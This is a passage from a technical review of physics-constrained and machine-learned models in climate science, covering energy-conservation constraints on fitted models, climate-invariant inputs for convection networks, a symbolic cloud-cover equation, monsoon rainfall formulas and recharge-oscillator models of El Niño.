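Someone who observes only $x$ sees cubic damping, although the underlying exchange conserves energy.

Kondrashov and colleagues accepted that constraints can prevent blow-up but argued that the energy rule is too narrow. They pointed out that models of sea surface temperature, which many El Niño forecasts use, have energy terms that are linear in temperature, not quadratic. The rule can also exclude sensible population models. When predators eat prey at a rate $xy$, the prey equation contains $-xy$ and the predator equation $+xy$. This exchange conserves the total $x + y$ but not the sum of squares, so the energy rule would forbid the model.

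They therefore proved a more general condition, that some function of the state, not necessarily the energy, must decrease whenever the state is far from the centre. In one test on a simplified climate model, the fit had no data on the fast variables, but with energy-conserving terms it reproduced the main statistics of the slow ones. In a chaotic population model, requiring only that populations stay positive was enough to prevent blow-up.

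The two sides were partly judging models by different standards. A seasonal forecast starts from an observed state and runs for perhaps a year, so it may never come near the threshold beyond which the model's values grow without limit. Researchers need runs of many centuries to estimate how often extreme El Niños occur, and those runs are much more likely to cross it.

Peavoy, Franzke and Roberts (2013), in *Systematic Physics Constrained Parameter Estimation of Stochastic Differential Equations*, sampled many sets of model coefficients, drawing a set more often the more plausible it was given the data. Without a stability condition, about 40 percent of the sets gave unstable, unphysical models. The figure is specific to their models and sampling method, but it means that a good match with the data did not rule out physically impossible models. They expect the share of stable models to shrink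 as the number of variables grows.

The models of Peavoy and colleagues contain cubic terms, which appear when fast variables are eliminated, as in the equation above. These terms determine the behaviour far from the origin. Their contribution to the energy budget has the form $\mathbf{v}^T M \mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ lists all products of two variables. If the matrix $M$ is negative definite, the cubic terms remove energy in every state except zero. Peavoy and colleagues sample only matrices of this kind. A model that meets this condition can be stable even if its quadratic terms create energy.

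### What the energy rule does not guarantee

A model whose quadratic terms conserve energy can still grow without bound. For example, if the second equation of the pair becomes $dy/dt = +y - bx^2$ and $x$ starts at zero, then $x$ stays at zero and $y$ grows as $e^t$ forever. The quadratic terms still cancel, but nothing removes the energy that the linear term supplies. The rule does prevent blow-up in finite time, because the remaining terms can make the energy grow at most exponentially.

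Mou remarks on this gap, citing earlier work by Kaptanoglu and co-workers, and proves what closes it. Suppose that the linear terms damp the state in every direction, at a rate of at least $\mu$. Then the long-run average energy of a model with constant forcing $D$ and noise strengths $\sigma_i$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{|D|^2}{2\mu} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)$$

For the original pair with noise of strength 1 in both equations and no forcing, the limit is 1 and the true average is 0.5.

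| Quadratic terms | Linear terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can create energy | Damp every direction | Some runs can become infinite in finite time |
| Conserve energy | Feed a direction that nothing drains | Energy grows without limit but stays finite at any moment |
| Conserve energy | Damp every direction | Average energy stays bounded |

The condition in the last row is too strict for many climate models. Peavoy and colleagues note that some linear terms have to produce growth, since they represent the early development of important weather systems and waves. In such models the quadratic terms transfer energy from the growing variables to the damped ones. In Lorenz's system, for example, the linear terms add energy at $X = Y = 1$ and $Z = 0$, yet its runs remain bounded.

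Ouala, Brunton and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded Nonlinear Forecasts of Partially Observed Geophysical Systems with Physics-Constrained Deep Learning*, use a weaker condition that covers this case. It comes from Schlegel and Noack. The quadratic terms must conserve energy, and there must be some point around which the linear terms damp every direction, though this point need not be the origin. For Lorenz's system, one can measure the distance from $Z = 38$, which is $\sigma + r$:

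$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[X^2 + Y^2 + (Z - 38)^2\right], \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = -10X^2 - Y^2 - \tfrac{8}{3}(Z - 19)^2 + 963$$

Far from the centre the negative terms outweigh 963, so every run returns to a bounded region and stays there. Ouala and colleagues built the condition into neural models of Lorenz's system, a larger Lorenz model and a simplified ocean flow. Of the methods they compared, only theirs produced both accurate short forecasts and realistic long runs.

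Mou's 2026 method imposes only the energy rule and estimates the linear terms and the noise from the data, so boundedness is not guaranteed. One of its tests uses the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional relative of the fluid equations, in a version that feeds energy into long waves and removes it from short ones. Mou compared several models with two, four or six waves:

| Model | Two waves | Four waves | Six waves |
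|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from the equation | Unstable | Unstable | Stable |
| Least-squares fit | Stable | Stable | Unstable |
| Least-squares fit with noise | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Fit with energy rule and noise | Stable | Stable | Stable |

The derived models conserve energy in their quadratic terms, but those with two and four waves still failed. Based on the coefficients Mou lists, the two-wave model failed because both of its waves gain energy, at rates of 0.01 and 0.00625, and it lacks the shorter waves that would have removed that energy. According to Mou, a model fitted to data can compensate for the missing waves with extra damping in its linear terms.

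A stable model can still be inaccurate. With two waves and with six, the constrained model's error was slightly larger than the signal, so a model that always predicted zero would have scored better. With four waves, the error was about half the signal. Mou also tested a simplified ocean circulation with 5 to 30 variables. The constrained fit was stable at all six sizes, while the plain least-squares fit was stable only with five variables.

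### Energy depends on the variables

The energy rule requires someone to know which combination of the variables is the energy. Take the original pair with $b = 1$ and record $y$ in units half as large, so that $Y = 2y$. The equations become

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 0.5xY, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = -Y - 2x^2$$

The behaviour is exactly the same, but the coefficients 0.5 and −2 no longer add up to zero. The conserved quantity is now $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + Y^2/4)$, so a fit required to conserve $x^2 + Y^2$ would exclude the correct equations.

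The sum of squares of a model's variables is not always proportional to its energy. In one of the test models of Harlim and colleagues, the squares of two wave variables count half as much as the square of the wind. In Mou's ocean test the EOFs come from vorticity, so half the sum of squares is enstrophy, the measure of small-scale rotation, and the constraint conserves enstrophy instead of energy. This is still appropriate, because advection in two-dimensional flow conserves enstrophy too. For latent variables such as the $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ that a neural network found in sea surface temperatures, no one knows the right combination, because any mixture of them would serve equally well as latent variables.

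The rule can also be wrong for the system at hand. The Charney-DeVore model, a six-variable model of an atmosphere that switches between flow regimes over mountains, violates 2 of the 56 conditions that apply to six variables. Mou compared three fits to simulated data from this model and measured the average error in the quadratic coefficients:

| Conditions imposed | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9 percent |
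| All 56, including the two false ones | 15.5 percent |
| Only the 54 true ones | 14.0 percent |

Imposing two false conditions along with the true ones gave a much better fit than imposing none, because the constraints reduced the effect of noise more than the false ones distorted the result. Improved accuracy is therefore weak evidence that every part of an imposed law is true.

### Mechanisms that the constraint cannot choose between

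Every value of $b$ in the two-variable model satisfies the energy rule, including zero and negative values, so the rule does not determine whether the two variables interact or in which direction. In a more realistic example, Harlim and colleagues simulated an atmosphere with 57 variables, one of them an east-west jet, and gave their method only noisy measurements of the jet. A three-variable model that conserves energy and has a memory of its past reproduced the jet's lopsided distribution and the rate at which its correlations fade. A similar model without memory also conserves energy but reproduced neither, so only the data could distinguish the two models.

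Harlim and colleagues prove that in a related three-variable model, reversing the sign of the coupling between the jet and the mountains leaves the jet's long-run statistics unchanged. Both versions also obey the energy rule exactly, so neither that rule nor the jet's long-run statistics can determine the sign, however long the record.

### Imposed laws and found laws

Mou's constrained fits satisfy the energy conditions to about 17 decimal places. This confirms that the computer did the arithmetic correctly but is not evidence about the physical system, because the fit could not have returned anything else. A cancellation counts as evidence only when the method could have produced a different result, as in Loiseau and Brunton's test on Lorenz's system. They constrained only the linear terms in the equation for $X$, and the fit returned $-0.999\,XZ$ in the second equation and $+0.999\,XY$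 in the third. Similarly, if people force a cloud formula to give no cloud in dry air, that result is not evidence about the physics.

Researchers can test a conservation law by fitting a model without it and checking how far the result departs from it, but this can need more data than a single simulation provides. In a single unconstrained fit to the Charney-DeVore model, the two false conditions showed violations of 0.086 and 0.013, while one of the true conditions showed 0.097. The false conditions showed larger violations than all the true ones only after Mou averaged over eight independent simulations, at 0.065 and 0.063 against a maximum of 0.060 for the true ones. An unconstrained fit to the single Pacific record could therefore easily show violations of a law that the ocean obeys.

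## Do hand-chosen physical inputs help in a climate the model has not seen?

Enforcing conservation laws does not make a learned closure reliable in a warmer climate. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) reports that a neural network for convection made large errors under 4 °C of warming, even when its developers forced it to obey conservation laws to machine precision. Changing the inputs helps much more than enforcing these laws. But the best hand-chosen inputs work because people already know how those quantities behave as the climate warms, which limits what we can conclude from a successful fit.

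### Why warming pushes the inputs out of range

Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air. The maximum, the saturation specific humidity, rises by about 7 percent per degree, so 4 degrees of warming raise it by a factor of $1.07^4 \approx 1.31$. Suppose the air at some height can hold at most 10 grams of vapour per kilogram in the training climate. At 90 percent relative humidity it contains 9 grams. After the warming it can hold 13.1 grams, so at the same 90 percent relative humidity it contains 11.8 grams, more than any air at that height in the training data.

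How a model handles 11.8 depends on its type. A linear regression extends its fitted line. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives the answer for the most similar case it was trained on, so it treats 11.8 like 10. A neural network's prediction depends on its learned weights, and Beucler and colleagues found that networks trained in different ways on the same data can disagree drastically outside the training range.

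Learned models do worst in the tropics when the climate warms. Air over Europe that warms by 4 degrees resembles air that already exists further south, but the training climate contains nothing like the air over a tropical ocean 4 degrees warmer than today's.

### Three rewritten inputs

One remedy is to rewrite the inputs so that their range hardly moves when the climate warms. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) replaced specific humidity with relative humidity and rescaled the outputs as well. Both steps helped, but errors remained because convection reaches higher in a warmer atmosphere. Beucler and colleagues then rewrote three inputs:

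- **Specific humidity** became relative humidity, which stays almost entirely between 0 and 1 in any climate.
- **Temperature** became buoyancy: how much lighter than its surroundings a parcel of surface air would be at each height if it rose without mixing. Subtracting the average warming from every temperature would not work, because the top of the weather layer stays at about the same temperature when the surface warms.
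- **Latent heat flux**, the energy that evaporation carries into the air, grows with how far the surface air is from saturation. Dividing by this deficit leaves a quantity that depends mainly on wind speed and air density, which change less with warming. This works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same rule.

They tested the idea in three atmospheric models: an ocean-covered planet, a similar model with realistic continents, and a separately built model of an idealized ocean world. In the first two they trained networks on a climate 4 degrees colder than the reference and tested them on one 4 degrees warmer. Across that gap of 8 degrees, saturation humidity rises by about 72 percent. The table gives mean squared errors for heating and moistening on the ocean planet, in W²/m⁴:

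| Trained on the cold climate | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, rewritten inputs | 295 | 671 |
| Neural network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 |

In the cold climate the choice of inputs made almost no difference, so a test there could not have shown which network to trust. In the warm climate the raw network did much worse than plain linear regression, and the rewritten inputs cut its error to a fifth. A network trained on the warm climate had an error of about 360. With continents the improvement was smaller, with the error falling from 709 to 292.

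Relative humidity accounted for most of the improvement. In the warm tropics, using it as an input reduced the error by a factor of 5 to 10 with no other changes. Early experiments suggested that rewriting temperature made the results worse on its own and helped only in combination with relative humidity. The rewritten inputs were not enough for every kind of change. When the network trained on the cold ocean planet was applied to the cold planet with continents, its error was 297, compared with 242 for linear regression on raw inputs. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a normalization layer reduced the network's error to 224.

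The network received no data from the warm climate, but the people who chose its inputs knew a good deal about warm climates. Climate scientists have argued since the 1960s that relative humidity changes little with warming. Beucler and colleagues also ranked their candidate transformations by how well a network trained at −4 °C performed in the reference climate of one model, and kept the +4 °C runs and the other two models as a check. The check tested the assumption that air with the same relative humidity and buoyancy heats and moistens in nearly the same way in the cold and warm climates, and the assumption held in all three models. The good result is not evidence that relative humidity stays constant, since that was the reason for choosing it. For each model, the same simulation code produced both the training and test climates, so a process that the code leaves out could still make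 the assumption fail in the real atmosphere.

### Learning the inputs from unlabelled warm air

Rewriting inputs by hand takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) instead lets a network find suitable inputs. The network receives profiles of temperature and water from the present climate and from a simulation 4 degrees warmer. It receives the correct outputs, such as the rate at which cloud water turns into rain, only for the present climate, so it has no data on how convection responds to the warmer air.

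CERA first uses an autoencoder to turn the temperature and water at each height into three numbers and reconstruct the originals from them. One of the three numbers holds whatever differs between the climates and is not used for prediction. The other two go to a second network that predicts the outputs, and during training they have to follow the same distribution in both climates. CERA measures the mismatch with the Earth Mover's Distance. For a single number, this is the average difference between the values from the two climates after each set is sorted and the values are paired in order. If the values are 1, 2 and 3 in the present climate and 2, 3 and 5 in the warm one, the differences are 1, 1 and 2 and the distance is 4/3.

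The autoencoder could minimize this penalty by turning every profile into the same number, which would make the two distributions match perfectly but contain no information. The reconstruction step discourages this, and Liu and O'Gorman set the penalty to the largest value they tested at which the numbers still varied.

They compared CERA with a network on raw inputs and one on relative humidity and buoyancy. The scores are the share of variance explained, $R^2$, averaged over five outputs:

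| Inputs | Warm-climate data used in training | Present climate | +4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature and water | None | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | None | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | Inputs only | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA's lead over the hand-made inputs depends on the set-up. When Liu and O'Gorman retrained the networks with the inputs and outputs of the earlier study, CERA and the hand-made inputs scored about the same at +4 °C. The hand-made inputs also gave the most consistent results over five random seeds, probably because CERA learns a somewhat different representation each time. The network with hand-made inputs predicted too little rain throughout the warm tropics. CERA matched the most extreme rates, above 300 millimetres per day, but predicted too few events between 40 and 300. It also lost skill in the lowest layer of the tropical air. None of these networks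 ran inside a climate model.

CERA needs a sample of warm air in place of knowledge about warm climates. Liu and O'Gorman suggest taking the sample from existing climate models or adding a warming signal to observations, and either way the result depends on the source. Matching distributions also does not guarantee that the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same. If identical values of CERA's two numbers led to more rain in a warmer world, the training data would not show it. The same is true of relative humidity and buoyancy, but there scientists can at least argue about whether the relationship should hold. It is not clear what CERA's numbers represent, and Liu and O'Gorman propose using symbolic regression to find out.

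### From 24 candidates to one cloud equation

A written equation makes such an argument easier because every input and its effect are visible. Grundner and colleagues reached their cloud-cover equation in several steps, and people made decisions at each one. They first used neural networks to select from the 24 candidate features described earlier. They trained a network on each feature alone, kept the best feature, then tested each remaining feature alongside it, and so on. This avoids testing every combination, which would take more than 2,000 networks for sets of three alone. Averaged over ten runs, the order of selection was relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the vertical gradient of relative humidity.

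Linear and polynomial models also picked relative humidity first, even though Grundner and colleagues had defined the clouds in the detailed simulation by their water and ice alone. The algorithms preferred relative humidity to the pressure, temperature and specific humidity from which it is calculated.

PySR then searched for formulas that use the first five features. Together with a second program, it produced about 600 equations. The researchers kept those that explained more than 90 percent of the variance, that they could interpret, and that met most of seven conditions. Cloud cover must stay between 0 and 100 percent and be zero when the air contains no cloud water or ice. It must not fall when relative humidity, cloud water or cloud ice increases, and must not rise with temperature. The formula should also be smooth. In the simulation data, the relative humidity condition held in every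 subset they checked, but the conditions on water, ice and temperature held in only about three quarters of them, so some of the conditions are simplifications even of the simulation.

The equation they chose adds three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
f &= I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \\
I_1 &= 0.44 + 1.16\,r - 0.0145\,t + 2.03\,r^2 + 0.00066\,t^2 r \\
I_2 &= a^3\left(g + 3\ \text{km}^{-1}\right)g^2 \\
I_3 &= -\frac{1}{q_c/1.16 + q_i/0.31 + 1.06}
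\end{aligned}$$

Here $r$ is relative humidity minus its average of 0.60, and $t$ is temperature minus its average of 257 kelvin. $g$ is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height, and $a$ is 0.585 kilometres. $q_c$ and $q_i$ are cloud water and cloud ice in milligrams per kilogram of air. $f$ is the cloud fraction, limited to the range 0 to 1 and set to 0 if there is no cloud water or cloud ice.

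$I_1$ describes the familiar effect of humid air and cold air. $I_3$ removes almost all cloud when water and ice are scarce and has little effect when they are plentiful. One milligram of ice reduces the penalty from 0.94 to 0.23, while one milligram of water reduces it only to 0.52. Grundner and colleagues attribute the difference to the detailed simulation, where large amounts of ice in one place are rare. The same average amount of ice is therefore spread over more of the small cells, each of which counts as cloudy.

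$I_2$, the surprising term, peaks when relative humidity drops by 2 percentage points for every 10 metres of height ($g = -2$ per kilometre). This happens at the top of marine stratocumulus, the thin, low cloud decks that cover cool oceans off California or Peru. For air at average relative humidity and 12 °C, with 20 milligrams of cloud water and this gradient, $I_1 = 0.04$, $I_2 = 0.80$ and $I_3 = -0.05$, which gives 78 percent cloud cover. Without $I_2$, the sum is slightly negative and the predicted cloud cover is zero.

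Part of the formula's good behaviour comes from a correction. Because of the term $2.03\,r^2$, the formula would have predicted more cloud as very dry air dried further, so the researchers put a lower limit on the relative humidity it uses. This limit affects about 1 percent of the samples. They count six of the seven conditions as met. As with imposed conservation laws, meeting the conditions is not evidence for the conditions themselves.

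How close the equation comes to the neural networks depends on the measure. Its $R^2$ is 0.94, compared with 0.96 for a network with the same five inputs, but its typical error is about 10 percentage points of cloud cover, compared with about 5.5 for a network with all 24 inputs. A network with only four inputs also did slightly better than the equation, so the networks fit the relationship better as well as using more information.

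Grundner and colleagues applied all the models to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. Without refitting, none of them explained more than 15 percent of the variance, partly because ERA5 contains up to twice as much cloud ice and less cloud water than the training data. The equation adapted fastest. After a refit to a single column of air at one moment, its typical error was 12 points, against 14 for the best networks, but the best networks overtook it again with a year of data from one column. The refit left the linear terms of $I_1$ nearly unchanged but made the thresholds for water and ice about six times larger, and it halved $a$, which shrinks $I_2$ by 87.5 percent. The form of the equation carried over better than its constants did. Because ERA5 describes today's climate, these results are little evidence of how the models would perform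 in a warmer one.

### Which input brought the gain?

In *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value*, Beucler, Grundner and colleagues (2024) plotted error against number of parameters for the old cloud scheme, polynomials, written equations and neural networks. To find out where the improvement over the old scheme came from, they moved along the Pareto front and asked whether each gain came from a better formula for the same inputs or from an additional input.

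Adding temperature to relative humidity in a linear formula was enough to beat ICON's standard scheme, even after that scheme was retuned to the same data. The effect of the gradient of relative humidity is clearest in two networks that differ only in this input. Including it cut the unexplained variance from 5.6 to 3.8 percent, with the improvement concentrated in the low cloud decks off the west coasts of the Americas and southern Africa. This comparison is stronger evidence for the input's value than a ranking by a post hoc explanation method, because it changes only that input and measures the result.

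It is still unclear what the input does. Several models used the gradient, but its coefficient was positive in some and negative in others. A quadratic formula on the Pareto front contained a term that reduced cloud cover when ice and water occurred together, which Beucler, Grundner and colleagues interpret as a correction for other errors in the formula. Grundner and colleagues also found that removing $I_2$ and refitting the rest reduced accuracy slightly on the simulation data and not at all on ERA5. Their training simulation, with its 2.5-kilometre grid, represents shallow clouds poorly, and ERA5's clouds come partly from a weather model with its own cloud scheme. The two data sets disagree about the clouds for which the new input was supposed to matter.

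### Tests inside a running climate model

The 2025 test in ICON gives some support to the gradient term. With both versions tuned automatically, the new equation reduced the global error in cloud cover by 15 percent compared with the old scheme. The error fell by 24 percent off California, 50 percent off Chile and Peru and 53 percent off Australia, all regions of low cloud decks, where $I_2$ is most active. Over Canada and Greenland, where the old version already had too much cloud, the new one had up to 23 percent more.

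Grundner and colleagues also ran the model for 20 years with the sea surface 4 degrees warmer. The equation uses temperature itself as an input, and warming shifts that input. At average relative humidity, 4 degrees of warming lowers the cloud fraction by about 0.06 if nothing else changes. In much hotter air, the formula would produce an artefact, with full cloud cover above 60 percent relative humidity and clear sky below it. This did not happen at +4 °C. Cloud tops rose, low clouds thinned out in the tropics and middle latitudes, Arctic low clouds increased and total cloud cover fell by 1.65 percent. The researchers consider these changes plausible because they agree with observations, theory and other climate models. There was no detailed simulation of the warmer climate to compare with, so the run shows that the equation doesn't produce obviously wrong results at +4 °C, but not how accurate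 it is.

*Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation* (2025) compares inputs more directly. It trained two versions of a convection scheme on the present climate, one with total water as the humidity input and one with relative humidity. The two did equally well offline in the present climate. Each version then ran inside a climate model with the sea 4 degrees warmer. With total water, the error rose from 0.651 millimetres per day in the present climate to 0.976. With relative humidity, it was 0.845 in the warmer climate. Relative humidity thus removed about 40 percent of the added error, a much smaller gain than the fivefold reduction in the offline tests of Beucler, Gentine and colleagues. The version with relative humidity also had some larger errors, possibly because of too much cloud water.

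Good inputs do not make up for problems that appear only when a learned scheme runs inside a climate model. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, put a machine-learned scheme for cloud microphysics, the formation and growth of droplets and ice, into the ICON climate model. It ran stably in decade-long simulations only after they added physical constraints and tested it repeatedly in the full model. They report that strong offline scores were not enough, and the scheme has not yet reduced the model's average errors.

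### Equations for monsoon rain

Theory guided the choice of features for the cloud equation. In a more recent case, it also guided the search settings. Ferretti, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation*, looked for formulas for summer rain in 21 years of ERA5 data. Existing theory summarizes the lower atmosphere in one number, a buoyancy measure that rises when the air near the surface is warm and moist and falls when the air above is dry.

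Ferretti and colleagues used the land fraction, two surface heat fluxes and vertical profiles of relative humidity, $\theta_e$ and $\theta_e^*$ as inputs. The equivalent potential temperature $\theta_e$ combines the heat and moisture of air in a single value in kelvin, and $\theta_e^*$ is the value the same air would have if it were saturated. They preferred these profiles to plain temperature and humidity because convection theory uses them. A neural network learned how much weight to give each height and condensed each profile into one number. PySR then searched for formulas three times for each set of inputs, each time with a different random seed and a different 2.5 percent of the data. The researchers chose among the results by accuracy, physical interpretability and, where possible, agreement between seeds.

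The formula that uses only the state of the air gives the rain in three hours, in millimetres, as

$$P = \exp\left(0.00114\,\max(M, I)^3\right) - 1$$

with $P = 0$ if the result is negative. The moisture term $M$ is 0.41 kelvin for every percentage point by which relative humidity exceeds its average. The instability term is $I = \theta_e - 1.045\,\theta_e^* + 26$ kelvin. If $M$ is 10 the formula gives 2.1 millimetres, whether $I$ is 2 or 9. This differs from the buoyancy measure, which adds moisture and instability together.

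| Model | Share of rainfall variance explained on later years |
|---|---|
| Formula in the buoyancy measure | 0.28 |
| Formula above | 0.32 |
| With a correction from surface variables | 0.37 |
| With a correction from surface variables and the state of the air | 0.42 |
| Neural network with the same condensed inputs | 0.50 |
| Neural network with full profiles | 0.58 |

Ferretti and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that moisture and instability compete instead of adding up. All three seeds produced the maximum of $M$ and $I$, which suggests that this form is not an accident of the search. But a refitted formula that adds the cubes of the two terms, with one more constant, explains 0.31 of the variance, compared with 0.32 for the maximum. When both terms are large, rain in ERA5 increases with both, which the maximum cannot reproduce.

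The signs are better evidence. Rain increases with relative humidity and $\theta_e$ and decreases with $\theta_e^*$, as theory expects, and nothing in the fit required this. The exception was one formula whose correction reversed sign over land, so that for 11 percent of the samples more energetic surface air meant less rain. The researchers added a term by hand that removed the reversal, and the accuracy stayed at 0.42. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, so the choice of the physically sensible one rests on theory.

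The most accurate formula links surface heating to the state of the air, so that over the ocean a strong heat flux goes with extra rain mainly when $\theta_e$ is high. But PySR applies a complexity penalty to each variable, and at the usual penalty the search kept returning corrections that used only surface variables. The link appeared when Ferretti and colleagues halved the penalty on atmospheric variables for this search. It raises the fraction of variance explained over the ocean from 0.43 to 0.52, so it is more than an artefact of the setting. Still, a reader who saw only the final formula could not know that the researchers had lowered the penalty.

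The rainfall data also come from a model. ERA5 uses observations to constrain temperature and humidity but calculates precipitation with a convection scheme. Such schemes commonly depend on the buoyancy of rising air, so the equations may partly recover the scheme's own assumptions, as the turbulence searches recovered the mathematics of the filter.

The tests used the years 2018 to 2020 and did not include a warmer climate. With warming, relative humidity would probably change little, and so would $I$, because $\theta_e$ and $\theta_e^*$ rise together and their increases nearly cancel. But the correction over the ocean contains $\theta_e$ on its own. Four degrees of warming at constant relative humidity raise $\theta_e$ near the tropical sea surface by roughly 15 to 20 kelvin. With everything else unchanged, the correction would then multiply $P + 1$ by about 1.4 to 1.6, even if the air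 were no more unstable than before. Replacing $\theta_e$ in that term with its difference from $\theta_e^*$ might prevent this, but the correction would have to be refitted to see how much accuracy it loses.

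## Does a fitted model of El Niño explain El Niño?

A fitted model can explain El Niño when its equations already contain a mechanism and the data only set the strength of each part. Whether the data can also pick out the right mechanism is much less certain. Between 1979 and 2022 the Pacific had about a dozen strong El Niño and La Niña events, and models that assume different causes reproduce the record about equally well. Most of these models extend the recharge oscillator, a pair of equations that Fei-Fei Jin proposed in 1997.

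### Two equations for a reservoir of warm water

In an ordinary year, the trade winds blow westward along the equator and pile up warm surface water near Indonesia. The thermocline, the boundary between the warm upper layer and the cold water below, is therefore deep in the west and shallow in the east, where cold water rises to the surface. During El Niño the winds weaken and the east warms, and the reverse happens during La Niña.

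The recharge oscillator describes this with two variables. $T$ is the departure of the eastern Pacific's surface temperature from normal, and $h$ is the departure of the thermocline's depth, averaged along the equator. Weeks and Tziperman (2025), in *Challenges in determining whether ENSO is a damped or a self-sustained oscillation*, write the simplest version as

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = RT + F_1 h + \zeta_T, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -\varepsilon h - F_2 T + \zeta_h$$

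The two $\zeta$ terms stand for random weather, mainly bursts of wind. Each of the four coefficients stands for a process. The values in the table come from a fit to ocean data for 1958 to 2020:

| Coefficient | Process | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | Bjerknes feedback: a warm east weakens the trade winds, less cold water rises, and the east warms further | −1.08 per year |
| $F_1$ | A deeper warm layer makes the rising water warmer | 0.19 °C per metre per year |
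| $F_2$ | The winds of a warm phase drain warm water away from the equator | 16.7 metres per °C per year |
| $\varepsilon$ | Slow ocean waves return the thermocline to its normal depth | 0.13 per year |

If the thermocline is 10 metres deeper than normal and the surface temperature is average, the surface warms at 1.9 °C per year. Once the surface is 1 °C warmer than normal, the warm layer above the thermocline thins by about 1.4 metres per month. It keeps thinning for as long as the surface is warm, so the thermocline becomes shallower than normal and cools the surface into La Niña. During La Niña, the warm layer thickens again.

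Without the weather terms, the equations have solutions proportional to $e^{\lambda t}$, where

$$\lambda^2 - (R - \varepsilon)\lambda + F_1F_2 - R\varepsilon = 0$$

The real part of $\lambda$ is the growth rate $\gamma$, and the imaginary part is the frequency $\omega$:

$$\gamma = \frac{R-\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{F_1F_2 - \frac{(R+\varepsilon)^2}{4}}$$

The fitted values give $\gamma = (-1.08 - 0.13)/2 = -0.605$ per year and $\omega = \sqrt{3.173 - 0.226} = 1.72$ radians per year. The period is $2\pi/1.72 = 3.66$ years, which is realistic for ENSO. But the oscillation loses about 89 percent of its amplitude each cycle, so in this version of the model El Niño recurs only because the weather keeps restarting it.

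### A coefficient that changes sign with the variable

The fitted $R$ is negative, although it is supposed to represent a feedback that amplifies warming. *Realistic ENSO Dynamics Requires a Damped Nonlinear Recharge Oscillator* (Han, Fedorov and Vialard, 2025) compares the coefficients of earlier studies and traces the problem to the choice of $h$. $R + \varepsilon$ was negative in studies that averaged the thermocline over the whole equatorial Pacific and positive in those that used only the western Pacific.

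A change of variable shows why. The thermocline in the west becomes shallower during El Niño, so suppose its depth is $h_w = h - 7T$, which is 7 metres less than $h$ for every degree of warming. Rewriting the equations above in terms of $T$ and $h_w$ changes $R$ to $-1.08 + 7 \times 0.19 = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon$ to $0.13 + 7 \times 0.19 = 1.46$. The growth rate is still −0.605 and the period still 3.66 years, and both versions produce the same temperatures.

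The sign of $R$ therefore depends on the choice of variable as well as on the ocean. Han and colleagues prefer the western Pacific because both coefficients can then be positive, as the physical account requires, but they add that this choice doesn't reproduce ENSO any better. As with the latent variables for sea surface temperature, the growth rate and the period are safer to interpret than the individual coefficients.

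### Adding the other oceans

The extended recharge oscillator connects this pair of equations to the rest of the tropics. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable El Niño predictability from climate mode interactions*, added eight indices of sea surface temperature because earlier research had linked each of them to ENSO. Two describe the Pacific north and south of the equator, three the Indian Ocean and three the Atlantic. One of the Indian Ocean indices is the Indian Ocean Dipole, the temperature contrast between the western and eastern sides of that ocean.

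Each of the ten variables can influence itself and the other nine, which takes 100 linear coefficients. There are only three nonlinear terms: $T^2$ and $Th$ in the temperature equation for ENSO, and the square of the Indian Ocean Dipole index in that index's own equation. Each of the 103 coefficients varies with the season, as a constant plus a yearly and a half-yearly wave, so it needs five numbers. That makes 515 fitted numbers, plus 20 for the noise. Zhao and colleagues set the other nonlinear terms to zero because the other indices are less skewed. They also left out noise whose strength depends on the state of the ocean. They consider such noise important, but it is hard to estimate from a record of this length.

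They fitted the coefficients by regressing each month's change on that month's values, using data from 1979 to 2022. That gives 528 months for the 60 coefficients in the temperature equation, or fewer than nine per coefficient. Zhao and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least ten, and neighbouring months are so alike that the effective number of months is smaller still.

The forecasts are still very good. For the years used in the fit, the correlation between forecast and observed temperature stayed above 0.5 up to 18 months ahead. When Zhao and colleagues left out three years at a time and forecast those years, the model had skill up to 17 months ahead. In the strictest test, they fitted it to 1950–1999 and forecast 2002–2022. It did about as well as a leading neural network with far more parameters, and beyond nine months it beat the average of the physical models that forecasting centres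 run. The two-variable oscillator, with nonlinear terms but without the other oceans, only matched the average of the statistical models.

Zhao and colleagues also checked how much the short record harms the fit. They trained their model on one simulation from a climate model and used it to forecast another simulation from the same climate model. At every lead time up to 21 months, the correlation was less than 0.1 lower than for the training simulation. Errors in individual coefficients apparently do little damage to the forecasts.

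Even the strictest test was not completely blind. The model's coefficients were fitted to data from before 2000, but one of its eight indices, the Southern Indian Ocean Dipole, is based on a 2022 paper about El Niño events since the 2000s, which are the test years. The extended model also beat the two-variable oscillator when Zhao and colleagues tested on 1950–1970 and on 1972–1992, so its advantage is not limited to recent decades.

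### What switching off a coupling shows

A model with named variables allows experiments that would be impossible in the Pacific. Zhao and colleagues ran three kinds:

| Experiment | Effect on an index such as the Indian Ocean Dipole |
|---|---|
| Uninitialized | The forecast starts with the index at zero, and the index evolves freely from there |
| Decoupled | Very strong damping removes any departure within days |
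| Relaxed | The index follows its observed values throughout the forecast |

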